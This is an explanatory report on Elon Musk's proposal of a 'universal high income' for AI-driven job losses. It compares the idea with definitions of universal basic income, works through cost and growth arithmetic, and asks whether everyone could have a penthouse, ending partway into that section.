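# Musk's "universal high income" and how it differs from universal basic income

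## What Musk proposed and what a universal basic income is

Universal high income (UHI) is Elon Musk's name for a payment to everyone that would pay for a high standard of living, not just basic needs. Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, expects artificial intelligence and robots to do most of the work that people now do for wages, and he proposes UHI to support those people. The name is a play on universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to every individual with no means test and no work requirement. UBI is a much older idea, and its advocates have argued for decades over its exact definition. UHI has no comparable literature, only Musk's short posts and spoken answers, so any comparison has to start from his words.

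### The post of 17 April 2026

Musk's most concrete statement is a two-sentence post on X, the social network he owns. He posted it shortly after midnight on Friday 17 April 2026, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses*. He wrote that "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" was "the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI". He also predicted that the output of AI and robots would far exceed the growth of the money supply, so "there will not be inflation". He pinned the post, and The Washington Times (2026) counted more than 32 million views within hours. Some accounts date it a day earlier. Widerquist (2026), in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, a reply from a long-standing UBI advocate, gives Thursday 16 April, probably because midnight on the East Coast is 11 p.m. in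 New Orleans, where he was writing.

In the post, Musk proposed that the federal government send cheques to address unemployment caused by AI. He did not say how large the cheques would be, how often they would come or who would qualify for them. He also did not say where the government would find the money, when payments would begin or whether they would stop.

Musk did not specify in his post who would be eligible, and this gap has caused the most confusion. "Universal" suggests everybody, but "unemployment caused by AI" suggests people who have lost their jobs to it. The Washington Times described payments to Americans displaced by AI, while eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Universal High Income’ to Combat Rising AI Unemployment* described recurring cheques to every citizen, though "recurring" is eWeek's word, not Musk's. The first programme would be a kind of unemployment benefit, and some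 office would have to decide whether AI had caused each person's job loss. The second would not require that decision, but it would send money to a great many people who are still at work.

Particle News' *Musk Pushes 'Universal High Income' Government Checks to Offset AI Job Losses*, a digest of coverage from the week of Musk's post, found no bill, funding plan or administrative plan behind the proposal, and no response from the White House or federal agencies.

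### From "basic" to "high"

Nine years earlier, Musk was using the ordinary term. In February 2017, at the World Government Summit in Dubai, he told a minister of the United Arab Emirates that "some kind of universal basic income is going to be necessary". The Basic Income Earth Network, an international organisation for the study and discussion of UBI, reported the remark in full (BIEN, 2017), and his reasoning has changed little since. He said robots would do more and more jobs better than people could. Output would be extremely high, automation would bring "abundance", and almost everything would become very cheap. Musk stressed that he was predicting this, not wishing for it. He also thought that providing the income would be much easier than helping people who drew their sense of purpose from a job.

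Musk held that position for some years. *Elon Musk says AI will remove need for jobs* (McGlauflin and Abrams, 2023) cites a 2018 post in which he said a universal income would become necessary over time if AI took over most human jobs. It also cites a similar remark from 2021, when he announced that Tesla was building a humanoid robot.

Musk began saying "universal high income" instead of "universal basic income" in the autumn of 2023. The earliest use collected by the UBI campaigner Scott Santens is from a round table on AI safety on 18 September, where Musk was describing a future in which nobody would need to work. Santens's *Universal Basic Income or Universal High Income?* quotes him as saying that he "wouldn't even call it universal basic income" and that it was "probably universal high income". He was firmer on 2 November, when he told the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, on a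 stage in London, "We won't have universal basic income, we'll have universal high income."

Musk gave an odd reason for his London remark. Taylor (2023), in *Elon Musk says AI will create a future*, reports him saying that the result would be "some sort of level up, or an equalizer", because everyone would have access to the technology. That reason concerns who gets to use AI, and it has no obvious bearing on how large a government payment would be or whether there would be one. McGlauflin and Abrams noted at the time that he had not explained how the two incomes differed. Musk repeated the contrast on X that December and again in May 2024, each time in a single line. He went a little further in a 2025 post, quoted by Teslarati (2025), a news site that follows Tesla, in which he promised everyone "the best medical care, food, home, transport and everything else". That list of goods, which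 included no prices, is the closest he came to stating an amount.

In all his statements from 2023 to 2025, Musk predicted a universal high income but left open whether it would come from a government, a market or simply very low prices. In his April 2026 post, he recommended such an income and said who would pay it.

On 29 September 2026, Musk spoke to reporters outside the West Wing, with President Trump beside him, after a lunch Trump had given for technology executives. He said that by far the most likely outcome of AI was an "age of abundance" in which "we don't have just universal basic income, we have universal HIGH income" (Kanchwala, 2026, *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*). The word "just" is new. In London he had said there would be no UBI, but here the high income sounds like a basic income with more added. That reading depends on one word in an unscripted answer,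 so it is tentative.

He then promised everyone in the world better medical care than anyone present could get, himself included. In *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare*, Stanciuc (2026) writes that a reporter called out, "Not if they haven't got a job," and Musk answered that jobs had always changed. His example was the human "computers" who once filled whole buildings and worked out bank interest by hand, a job that nobody misses. Kanchwala adds that Musk cited the president as saying that unemployment had not risen and that demand for workers was strong.

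This fits poorly with the April post, which presented the cheques as a remedy for unemployment caused by AI. In September Musk expected jobs to evolve and saw no rise in unemployment, and he doesn't mention cheques in either account of those remarks. The two statements are compatible if he thinks the job losses will come later, but then the missing start date matters a good deal.

### What counts as a universal basic income

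UBI advocates have mostly treated Musk as one of their own, if an eccentric one. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, an article on BIEN's website, lists his UHI with ideas from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, and says that Musk pushes basic income "to the extreme". Whether UHI belongs on that list depends on the definition. The one that most researchers start from is BIEN's own, and BIEN's *About basic income* breaks it into five features:

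- Periodic: the money comes at regular intervals, for instance every month, and not as a single grant.
- Cash: people receive money to spend as they choose, where a benefit in kind would give them food, services or vouchers.
- Individual: each person gets a separate payment, and a household as such gets nothing.
- Universal: everyone gets it.
- Unconditional: nobody has to pass a means test, hold a job or show willingness to take one.

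Each of these rules out something that governments or reformers have seriously considered. The first excludes the lump sum at the start of adult life that Thomas Paine proposed in the 1790s. However, Van Parijs (2000), a Belgian philosopher and co-founder of BIEN, points out in *Basic Income* that a person could invest such a sum and live on the annuity. He also explains why it matters that a UBI is paid to individuals. Conventional welfare schemes pay each member of a couple less than a person living alone, because couples share rent, so officials have to check who lives with whom. A UBI pays the same either way, which makes these checks unnecessary.

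Universal basic income proposals differ in who gets paid and how much. Some advocates restrict the payment to citizens, while others include all legal permanent residents. Many would pay children a lower rate, and Van Parijs would suspend payment to prisoners, whose imprisonment already costs the public far more than a modest basic income. Rich people receive it too, but in most versions the better-off pay more in extra tax to fund the scheme than they get back.

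BIEN's definition specifies neither an amount nor a source of funding, so two of the gaps in Musk's post are also gaps in the definition of UBI. Van Parijs writes that a basic income may be more or less than a person needs to live on, and Torry (2024), in *Basic Income*, a history of the idea, observes that BIEN also leaves open what "all" means and how often "periodic" is. BIEN has a good reason for these gaps, since it wants one term to cover many rival schemes. But Musk was recommending a policy to a government, which would have to set an amount before it could send any payments.

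BIEN's *The Basic Income Earth Network's Definition of Basic Income* (2020) says that people often call a basic income "full" when it is stable and high enough, together with other social services, to help end material poverty and let everyone take part in social life. A lower one is called "partial" and would leave room for other benefits. Some supporters of a partial basic income see it as a first step towards a full one, while other advocates want a full one from the start. BIEN calls both labels highly controversial and has declined to make either official. This report calls a basic income "full" if it covers basic needs and "partial" if it doesn't.

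### Guaranteed minimum income and negative income tax

People often use "basic income" to refer to two other policies. A guaranteed minimum income pays a household the difference between what it already has and a set minimum. A negative income tax also pays the most to people who earn nothing, but the payment shrinks gradually as earnings rise, and people above a certain income pay ordinary tax instead. Milton Friedman proposed a negative income tax in 1962.

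If the floor is $12,000 a year, a guaranteed minimum income gives the missing $2,000 to someone who earns $10,000 from part-time work. The worker ends the year with $12,000, the same as if they had stayed at home, which is the standard complaint against such schemes. A negative income tax that withdraws 20 cents for each dollar earned would pay the worker $10,000, for a total of $20,000. A UBI pays the whole $12,000. If a flat tax of 20 per cent on all earnings funds it, the worker pays $2,000 in tax and also ends up with $20,000.

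That last match is no accident of the numbers. The economist Greg Mankiw used the same floor and the same rate to show that a UBI and a gradually withdrawn payment can come to the same thing at every level of income. York, in *Illustrating How a UBI and Means-Tested Transfers Can Be Equivalent*, works the case through for four people who earn nothing, $30,000, $60,000 and $90,000. Under either plan they end up with $12,000, $36,000, $60,000 and $84,000. What differs is the traffic through the treasury. Adding up York's figures, the UBI pays out $48,000 and collects $36,000 in tax, while the withdrawn payment pays out $18,000 and collects $6,000. The gross cost, meaning the sum of all payments, is well over twice as large for the UBI, and yet both plans leave the government $12,000 out of pocket and each of the four people with the same income. (A real scheme would have to find that $12,000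 somewhere. The example is about equivalence and does not balance the budget.)

Even when the arithmetic comes out the same, a UBI is paid before anyone assesses a person's income, while a negative income tax is normally paid afterwards. Someone who loses a job in March gets the April UBI payment as usual, but under a negative income tax they might have to wait for the tax office to reassess their income. Van Parijs acknowledges that the gap narrows if the authorities assess incomes monthly or pay the credit in advance. The delay could matter for a policy that Musk presents as a response to job losses.

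Most pilots in American cities pay a "guaranteed income" rather than a UBI. Stanford Basic Income Lab's *What is Basic Income?* defines a guaranteed income as regular, unconditional cash for a chosen group, typically people below some income threshold. If Musk's cheques went only to workers whom AI had displaced, they would be closer to a guaranteed income than to a UBI, whatever their size.

### Yang's $1,000 a month

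Most American readers will compare Musk's idea with Andrew Yang's. Yang ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020 on a "Freedom Dividend" of $1,000 a month for every adult citizen, employed or not. Unlike Musk, he specified the amount, how often it would be paid and who would get it. He also gave automation as a main reason for the payments, a diagnosis close to Musk's.

Measured against the poverty line, as is usual, the dividend was a partial basic income, at least for a person living alone. Santens puts the US poverty line in 2024 at $1,255 a month. The line was lower when Yang chose $1,000 some years earlier, but his figure fell a little short even then.

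Yang publicly answered Musk's post with what Fox Business called "tepid support". He wrote that it was clear that "AI will wind up funding universal income" and that he wanted it "ASAP", though Musk had given no date. He did not call the income either "basic" or "high".

The table sets Musk's post beside BIEN's definition. An empty cell marks a point on which Musk wrote nothing there.

| | UBI as BIEN defines it | Musk's post of 17 April 2026 |
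|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Left open | To deal with unemployment caused by AI |
| Payer | Left open | The federal government |
| Form | Cash | Cheques |
| Recipients | Everyone | "Universal", with no rule on eligibility |
| Unit | Each individual | |
| Frequency | Regular intervals | |
| Conditions | No means test, no work requirement | |
| Amount | Left open | "High", with no figure |
| Source of the money | Left open | |
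| Start and duration | Left open | |

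## Is a high income a different thing from a basic income?

Musk contrasts "high" with "basic", so whether he is offering something new depends on what "basic" means. People use the word in two senses when they talk about a basic income, and UHI differs from an ordinary UBI in only one of them.

### Two meanings of "basic"

"Basic" can refer to needs, in which case a basic income pays for food, rent, heating and other things a person can't do without. A UHI that also covered a spacious house and foreign holidays would go well beyond those needs, so it would be different from a UBI.

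"Basic" can also mean that the payment is a base, with all of a person's other income on top of it. Widerquist notes that the lowest possible income today is zero, while under a UBI the poorest person would have only the UBI, and anyone with a wage or a dividend would have more. This is true whether the UBI is $5,000 or $50,000 a year, so he concludes that a universal income is a basic income however high it is.

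Some advocates define UBI as a payment that covers *at least* basic needs, and a high income easily meets that minimum. Musk's contrast between a high income and a basic income holds only if "basic" means just enough for basic needs. Widerquist knows of no definition in use that would exclude a high payment.

### The argument that UHI is a large UBI

Widerquist calls UHI "little more than a rebranding" of UBI. Santens had reached the same view two years earlier, for much the same reasons. Their argument runs as follows:

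1. A UBI is any payment that meets BIEN's definition.
2. That definition contains no amount, so a payment can't fail to be a UBI by being too large or too small.
3. UHI meets every part of that definition.
4. So UHI is a UBI, and "high" describes only its size.

Santens says that $100 a month in the United States would still be a UBI, though far too low for most advocates, including him, and that $50,000 or $100,000 a year would also be a UBI. He adds that not everyone in the UBI movement likes a definition without an amount, since most want a payment that would at least end poverty.

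The fourth statement follows from the first three, but the third is weak. Widerquist assumes it when he describes "UBI or UHI" as a single unconditional payment to every citizen. Cheques for displaced workers alone would not be a UBI, however large, and Musk's post doesn't rule them out. Widerquist and Santens have shown that the size of a payment doesn't determine whether it is a UBI, but Musk has given too little detail for them to show that his proposal meets the rest of the definition.

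Santens thinks Musk insists on the contrast to answer a fear among his own fans that UBI is a trap, in which people would have to live on perhaps $1,300 a month while their jobs disappeared. McGlauflin and Abrams suggested that Musk may have been falling in line with peers who had turned against UBI. In October 2023, a few weeks before Musk spoke in London, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that a UBI would "turn people into zoo animals to be farmed by the state". Both explanations are guesses about motive. If the second is right, though, the new name doesn't help much, because Andreessen's complaint is that people should be useful and productive, and a larger payment would strengthen that objection.

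### The highest sustainable income

Widerquist also writes that he and Van Parijs have for decades argued for the highest sustainable UBI without thinking that its size required a different name.

In a 2000 essay for Boston Review, Van Parijs writes that a UBI is "basic" because it is "a material foundation on which a life can firmly rest". He says the definition has no connection with basic needs and that he favours the highest sustainable payment.

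His main reason is a view about justice. Van Parijs thinks people should be formally free, meaning that they have secure property rights and own themselves. But the right to turn down a bad job is worth little to someone who has no other way to pay the rent. He therefore argues that a just society would give the people with the least real opportunity as much of it as possible without violating anyone's formal freedom. Unconditional cash serves that aim because people can spend it on whatever they want to do with their lives, and larger payments serve it better.

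*Unjust inequalities* (2021), published by the Institute for Fiscal Studies in London, sets out the same standard more exactly. It treats the basic income as a gift that everyone receives. People who work, train or save receive more on top, and part of that is also a gift. A UBI at the highest sustainable level therefore gives those with least as much freedom as the economy can sustain, a rule philosophers call maximin, but it doesn't make people equally free.

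The payment has to be sustainable, which limits how high it can go. Suppose, with invented figures, that average income is $80,000 and a 25 per cent tax funds a UBI of $20,000 per person. If the government raises the tax to 40 per cent, people work and invest a little less and average income falls to $70,000, but the payment rises to $28,000. At 60 per cent, average income falls to $45,000 and the payment drops to $27,000, leaving less for the people who depend on it most. Of these three tax rates, 40 per cent gives the highest sustainable payment.

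Now suppose that robots do most of the work, so that output hardly depends on whether people want to earn. A 60 per cent tax might then leave average income at $70,000, and the payment would be $42,000. The same rule now gives a much larger sum. If Musk is right about the economy, a UBI that followed Van Parijs's rule would grow into a high income without a separate policy.

Santens makes a similar prediction in terms of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. He suggests starting a UBI at 25 per cent of GDP per head, a figure he credits to Van Parijs's 1995 book *Real Freedom for All*. He guesses that the best level today is between 18 and 33 per cent. He thinks the upper limit could reach 50 per cent or more in a highly automated economy, which would need less of its output for wages.

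Van Parijs wanted the highest sustainable UBI, but he also used the term for very small payments. Although in 2000 he believed that all the richer countries could already afford a UBI above subsistence, he thought it would be easiest and safest to start below that level. His Boston Review essay gives the example of about $250 a month in American terms, or $3,000 a year, with means-tested benefits for households that still fell short. He also counted Alaska's yearly dividend from its oil fund, which was $1,680 per resident in 1999, as a UBI already in place.

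Musk and Van Parijs differ in their reasons. Van Parijs and the political scientist Yannick Vanderborght later wrote that their plea for a UBI was "emphatically not based" on the proposition that "the robots are coming". They expected this misunderstanding in the American debate. The difference would matter if the robots arrived late, because Musk would lose his reason for paying a universal income, while Van Parijs would still have his and would only have to settle for a smaller amount.

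### Can a difference of degree become a difference of kind?

Journalists have mostly presented UHI as a new kind of proposal. eWeek's reporter wrote that Musk was "moving past the idea of a basic safety net", and contrasted him with economists who had debated UBI as a way to keep people fed and housed. McGlauflin and Abrams called UHI "an apparent superior" to UBI. Neither article gives an argument for the distinction, and eWeek's account of the earlier debate leaves out the advocates who wanted UBI to provide far more than food and housing.

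There is still a good argument for distinguishing a high income from a basic one. A mortgage and $20 lent to a friend both meet the definition of a loan, but mortgages have their own contracts and regulators because the sums are large enough to create problems that the $20 doesn't. Likewise, a payment that provides comfort might meet the definition of a UBI and still do something different from one that provides security.

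Van Parijs unintentionally gives this view some support. In the Boston Review essay, he argues that a UBI would not make permanent idleness attractive, because even a large one could not be expected to secure "a comfortable standard of living on its own". He expected people to use the money to take a break between jobs, work shorter hours, get more training or become self-employed. Under such a UBI, nearly everyone would still earn money but have more choice about how. Musk is promising the comfort that Van Parijs thought a UBI could not provide, and a payment that large could replace wages.

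Van Parijs was predicting what rich countries could afford, and his definition of UBI sets no upper limit on the payment, so a high amount doesn't put UHI outside it. But his defence of UBI against the charge of idleness would not work for a payment of Musk's kind, and anyone proposing one would need a new defence. A difference in amount can therefore become a difference in kind, in the sense that it changes which objections supporters have to answer.

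### A ladder of payments

The table compares six yearly payments with American GDP per head, which was $90,012 in 2025 according to *Gross domestic product per capita* (2026), a series from FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data service. The gross cost is the payment multiplied by about 340 million people, with children receiving the same as adults.

| Yearly payment per person | Share of GDP per head | Gross cost | Comparison |
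|---|---|---|---|
| $1,200 | 1.3% | $0.4 trillion | $100 a month, Santens's example of a UBI that is "too low" |
| $12,000 | 13% | $4.1 trillion | Yang's Freedom Dividend, which was for adults only |
| $16,330 | 18% | $5.6 trillion | The official poverty line for one person in 2025 |
| $50,000 | 56% | $17 trillion | More than the median adult's income |
| $90,012 | 100% | $31 trillion | All of GDP |
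| $100,000 | 111% | $34 trillion | More than all of GDP |

If "basic" means a base, the first four payments are all UBIs, with no threshold separating them. If it means basic needs, $1,200 and $12,000 are partial basic incomes, a full one begins roughly at the poverty line, and a high income begins somewhere above that, though Musk has not said where.

An income of $50,000 a year is a good candidate for a high income. The median American adult had an income of about $40,000 in 2024, so more than half of adults would receive more from the government than they had been living on. Most people with a job would be a good deal poorer than they are now if they gave it up and lived on $16,330, but most would not be if they received $50,000, at least if the economy could keep up the payments. Van Parijs's reassurance about idleness therefore no longer holds at the higher amount.

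Today's economy couldn't pay for a UBI of $50,000, which would take 56 per cent of GDP before the government had spent anything on schools, hospitals or the army. Federal, state and local governments already spend about 36 per cent of GDP. The two figures overlap, since a payment this large could replace most pensions and cash benefits, but the total would still leave little for wages and investment. Santens doesn't want an economy in which someone without a job gets $50,000 and a doctor earns only another $30,000. His upper guess for a UBI today is a third of GDP per head, or about $30,000.

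Sanjeev Sanyal, an economist who has advised India's finance ministry, warned that UHI "will bankrupt any government that attempts it", eWeek reported. The warning is fair for a payment of $50,000 in today's economy. But it can't be true of every universal payment, and Musk had given no amount for Sanyal to test.

A payment of $90,012 would also not be "basic" in the second sense, a base beneath other income. It equals GDP per head, so it would use up all the income there is and leave nothing for anyone to have on top of it. Santens calls this the theoretical limit. In practice the economy would fail long before payments reached it, because part of GDP consists of new machinery, buildings and public services, which people can't spend as cash, and a tax that took everything would leave nobody with a financial reason to produce.

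A universal income of $100,000 is arithmetically impossible at present, because the lowest income in a country can't be higher than the average, which is below $100,000. A government could print the cheques, but there would not be $100,000 worth of goods and services per person to buy at today's prices. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts growth in current-dollar GDP at an annual rate of 6.2 per cent. Even a full year at that pace, with no population growth, would bring GDP per head to only about $95,600, and part of the increase would be inflation.

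Santens would let the payment rise with the economy. At his starting share of 25 per cent of GDP per head, a UBI today would be about $22,500. A payment of $50,000 at the same share would require GDP per head of $200,000, which would take about 40 years of real growth at 2 per cent a year. If automation allowed the share to rise to 50 per cent, GDP per head of $100,000 would be enough. How soon a country could pay a high income therefore depends on both how much it produces and what share of that it can give away.

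### Where basic needs end

The poverty line gives the first meaning of "basic" a precise figure, but the figure is less solid than it looks. The $16,330 comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Poverty in the United States in 2025* (2026). Behind it is a calculation that used family spending data from 1955 and food prices from 1962. Officials took the cost of a very tight food budget, worked out a total income from the average share that families spent on food, and have raised the result with inflation ever since. (To decide who qualifies for assistance programmes, the government uses a slightly lower line, which HHS's *2026 Poverty Guidelines Computations* (2026) sets at $15,960 for one person.)

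A UBI that barely covers the basic needs of someone living alone would put a large household well above the poverty line. The line for a family of four is $32,970, only about twice the line for a single person, because people who live together share costs. Four individual payments of $16,330 would give that family $65,320.

The Congressional Research Service also reports a newer measure, the Supplemental Poverty Measure, that changes with how people live. It takes 83 per cent of what families at the median have recently spent on food, clothing, housing, utilities, and telephone and internet service, then adds a fifth for other necessities. Internet service did not exist in 1962. On this measure 13.1 per cent of Americans were poor in 2025, compared with 10.2 per cent on the official one.

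A measure of that kind would rise in the rich economy that Musk expects. If ordinary families spent three times as much on housing, the threshold would go up too, and a payment that looks high in 2026 might then only just cover basic needs. Even someone who insists on the first meaning of "basic" can't draw a permanent line between a basic and a high income, because what counts as high depends on the time and place.

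### Gross cost and net cost

Even at the poverty line, the gross cost in the table is $5.6 trillion. As in York's example, much of that money goes back to the government in tax, and the net cost excludes that amount.

In a hypothetical country of two people, Ana earns $20,000, Ben earns $80,000, and each receives a UBI of $10,000. The gross cost is $20,000. A flat tax of 20 per cent on earnings pays for it, with $4,000 from Ana and $16,000 from Ben. Ana gains $6,000 overall and ends the year with $26,000. Ben pays $6,000 more in tax than he receives in UBI and ends with $74,000. The net cost is $6,000, because only that much moves from Ben to Ana.

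Net cost is the better measure of how much a UBI redistributes, but it can make a large payment look easier than it is. If the UBI doubles to $20,000 each, the tax has to double to 40 per cent, and the net cost doubles to $12,000. At $50,000 each, the average income in this little country, the tax is 100 per cent. Ana and Ben both end up with $50,000, and neither gains anything by working. The net cost is still only $30,000, less than a third of the $100,000 gross cost, even though the scheme has become unworkable. With a flat tax, the gross cost determines the tax rate, so judging how a UHI would affect people's reasons to earn requires both figures.

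### What a poverty-ending UBI would cost

Widerquist and Jack Rossbach, of Georgetown University in Qatar, estimated the net cost of a UBI just large enough to end official poverty in the United States. They chose $16,000 a year for each adult and $8,000 for each child, and paired it with a hypothetical 50 per cent tax on all other income. The tax applies only until a household has paid back its whole UBI, which happens at an income known as the break-even point.

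A parent with one child, for example, receives $24,000. If the parent earns $12,000, the tax takes $6,000 and the family has $30,000. If the parent earns $48,000, the tax equals the UBI and the family breaks even. A single adult breaks even at $32,000.

Widerquist and Rossbach made this calculation for each household in a large Census Bureau survey, using its actual income and number of adults and children. They added up the gains of every household below its break-even point and weighted the results to represent the whole country. For 2024 the total was $783.7 billion, or 2.67 per cent of GDP. The gross cost of the same scheme was $4.86 trillion, more than six times as much. About 130 million people would have a net gain.

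The estimate is a good answer to the common objection that a UBI is unaffordable, which relies on multiplying the payment by the population. But it isn't a budget, and Widerquist and Rossbach don't present it as one. Their tax stops at the break-even point, so it doesn't raise the $783.7 billion, which would have to come from other sources. They also assume that people would earn as much as before. That is a strong assumption, because a family of four near its break-even point would lose almost 70 cents of each extra dollar to the hypothetical tax, payroll tax and income tax combined. And they count existing benefits such as Social Security as income, so their tax takes half of those too.

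They ran the same calculation for earlier years and found that the net cost had fallen from 9.35 per cent of GDP in 1967. After adjustment for inflation, the cost in dollars hardly changed, at $756 billion in 1967 and $784 billion in 2024, while the economy more than tripled in size. This supports Musk's general point that growth makes a universal income easier to afford. But the percentage fell so far only because the poverty line did not rise with the economy. If "high" means high by the standards of the day, a high income will have to rise with the economy, and growth alone will not make it cheap.

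Widerquist and Rossbach also priced a UBI 50 per cent larger, at $24,000 for each adult and $12,000 for each child. Its net cost was $1.93 trillion, or 6.59 per cent of GDP. That is about two and a half times the cost of the smaller UBI, because each household that benefits gains more, and 25 million more households benefit. Widerquist writes that for 9 per cent of GDP, roughly what ending poverty would have cost in 1967, the country could have "a pretty high UBI". If costs kept climbing at the same rate, 9 per cent would fund a little under $28,000 for each adult. That is well above the poverty line but about $12,000 less than the median adult already has.

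## Can everyone have a penthouse?

A payment of $28,000 a year would not rent a penthouse in Manhattan. Musk argues that the economy will grow until such limits stop mattering. He made that case on X on 18 April 2026 (the date is from the financial news site Barchart), one day after his post about the cheques. NDTV's *Elon Musk Envisions A Future Where "Everyone Can Have A Penthouse"* quotes the exchange, in which a user called @Not_the_Bee had written, "If everybody has a billion dollars, nobody really does," and then asked, "If money means nothing, what determines who gets the penthouse suite?"

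Musk replied that "everyone can have a penthouse if they want". He wrote that the output of goods and services would be "several orders of magnitude higher than today's economy", and added that Iain Banks's Culture novels were "the best imagining of how it will be".

The user asked how people would share something scarce. Musk denied that it would be scarce, and if he is right, nobody would need to decide who gets it. He could be wrong because output might not grow that much, or because extra output might not be able to supply penthouses.

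### How the Culture shares things out

The Culture, the setting of Banks's novels, is a fictional civilisation of about thirty trillion people, spread across the galaxy and run with the help of superintelligent machines. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk cites the novels as the inspiration for his predictions, and notes that Banks called himself a socialist. *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) describes an economy in which machines do the manufacturing and any work people do is more like a hobby. There is no market, and people can have almost anything they want, restrained by manners rather than prices. When a decision affects a whole community, its members vote.

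Banks's Culture also has room for everyone because it builds new land, which Musk doesn't mention in his reply. Most of its people live on Orbitals, artificial rings about three million kilometres across. Each has twenty times the surface area of the Earth and holds at most about 50 billion people, so it is less than half as crowded as the Earth was when Banks wrote. Banks conceded that the materials required were far beyond anything we can realistically imagine, and that such structures might be physically impossible.

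Some things are scarce even in the Culture. In *Look to Windward* (2000), more people want to attend a concert than can get tickets. In a passage quoted in *Banks, Iain M. The Culture series*, a post on a blog about economics in science fiction, people invite guests they can't stand to dinner, trade sexual favours and agree to go camping, all for tickets. They soon begin exchanging promises of future favours in a way that "sounds remarkably like money". The Culture's machines can build a world but can't fit everyone into the same concert, so Banks's characters still have to answer @Not_the_Bee's question, which they do by bargaining.

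### How fast output would have to grow

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so "several" means that output rises at least a hundredfold, and more naturally a thousandfold. Musk gave no date, which matters because any economy that keeps growing will eventually reach that level.

To multiply its output by *F* in *n* years, an economy has to grow each year by the *n*th root of *F*, minus one. A hundredfold rise requires growth of about 58 per cent a year for 10 years, or 26 per cent a year for 20. A thousandfold rise requires about 100 per cent a year for 10 years, which is a doubling every year, or 41 per cent a year for 20.

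Nothing in the historical record comes close for the world as a whole. *Eureka all day long* (2025), an article on growth and technology, puts world growth at 0.1 per cent a year over the 17 centuries before 1700, 0.5 per cent from 1700 to 1820 and 2.8 per cent in the twentieth century. At 2.8 per cent a year, output grew about sixteenfold, or a little over one order of magnitude, over the whole twentieth century, with its cars, antibiotics and computers.

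Growth has sped up before, and AI could speed it up again, but economists mostly expect a modest effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public. The median economist expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 per cent a year. The economists then had to imagine that by 2030 AI could run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots could do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. In that scenario, their median forecast for growth in 2050 rose only to 3.5 per cent. The AI experts' figure was 5.3 per cent, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

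That survey closed in February 2026, and AI has advanced a lot since then. But economists can be impressed by AI and still expect fairly ordinary growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) wrote in September that the explosion in capabilities technologists predicted was already happening. They still thought growth above 10 per cent was "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggested 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline. They have also bet that growth in American GDP per head will stay below 15 per cent in every year through 2033.

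Moll and Imas accept that standard theory allows explosive growth, because a shortage of workers no longer limits production once machines can replace them. But they argue that several things would have to happen together, including fast automation across the whole economy and AI that automates research. People would also have to keep spending heavily on what machines make, which is the condition that matters most for Musk's claim.

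Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all spending goes on automated goods, whose output doubles every year, and half on everything else, whose output grows by 2 per cent a year. The whole economy grows by about 51 per cent. Now suppose that automated goods become so cheap that they account for only 5 per cent of spending. The economy then grows by about 7 per cent, even though the output of automated goods still doubles every year. If people use the savings to buy well-located homes and other things that robots can't multiply, those things come to account for most spending.

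Musk is far more optimistic. He endorsed a post by Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas read this as growth of 100 per cent a year, the pace needed for a thousandfold rise in ten years. Musk has also predicted double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months, according to *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*. Even at 10 per cent a year, a hundredfold rise would take 48 years.

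The best support for yearly doublings comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which calculates how quickly a fully automated economy could reproduce its own machines. It uses input-output tables, which record what each industry needs from the others, and finds that such an economy could double in about a year. So Musk's pace isn't physically absurd. However, this is a maximum rate for an economy that concentrates on the industries most useful for making more machines, which would leave little capacity for building homes.

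Other optimistic scenarios fall well short of that pace. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) includes one in which artificial general intelligence gradually raises world economic growth from about 2 per cent a year to 18 per cent in 2045. Output would be about seven times today's level in 2045 and a hundred times in the early 2060s. Jack Clark of Anthropic has argued that American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under "singularity-like conditions", according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). That is less than 50 per cent above the 2025 level.

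| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Years to a hundredfold rise | Years to a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | World average in the twentieth century | 167 | 250 |
| 3.5% | Economists' forecast for 2050 if AI progress is rapid | 134 | 201 |
| 5% | Upper end of Moll and Imas's baseline | 94 | 142 |
| 5.3% | AI experts' forecast for 2050 if AI progress is rapid | 89 | 134 |
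| 15% | The limit in Moll and Imas's bet | 33 | 49 |
| 100% | One doubling a year | 7 | 10 |

AI's effect on overall productivity growth still appears small, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026). They completed most of the analysis in June 2026, and most firms were not yet using AI very intensively, so the finding is weak evidence about the 2030s.

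Musk may not need growth of several orders of magnitude, though. American GDP per head is about $90,000, so a tenfold rise would bring it to $900,000 a year for every adult and child, at today's prices. An economy growing at 5 per cent a year would reach that level in 47 years. A family of four with an equal share would then have $3.6 million a year, enough for a very large flat if builders could supply one at today's cost. A hundredfold rise would bring GDP per head to $9 million, and if some people still couldn't have a penthouse, slow growth would not be the reason.

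### What makes a home a penthouse

A penthouse is a top-floor flat, usually large, comfortable and in an expensive district. Musk's reply doesn't distinguish between these qualities, but more output supplies some of them far more fully than others.

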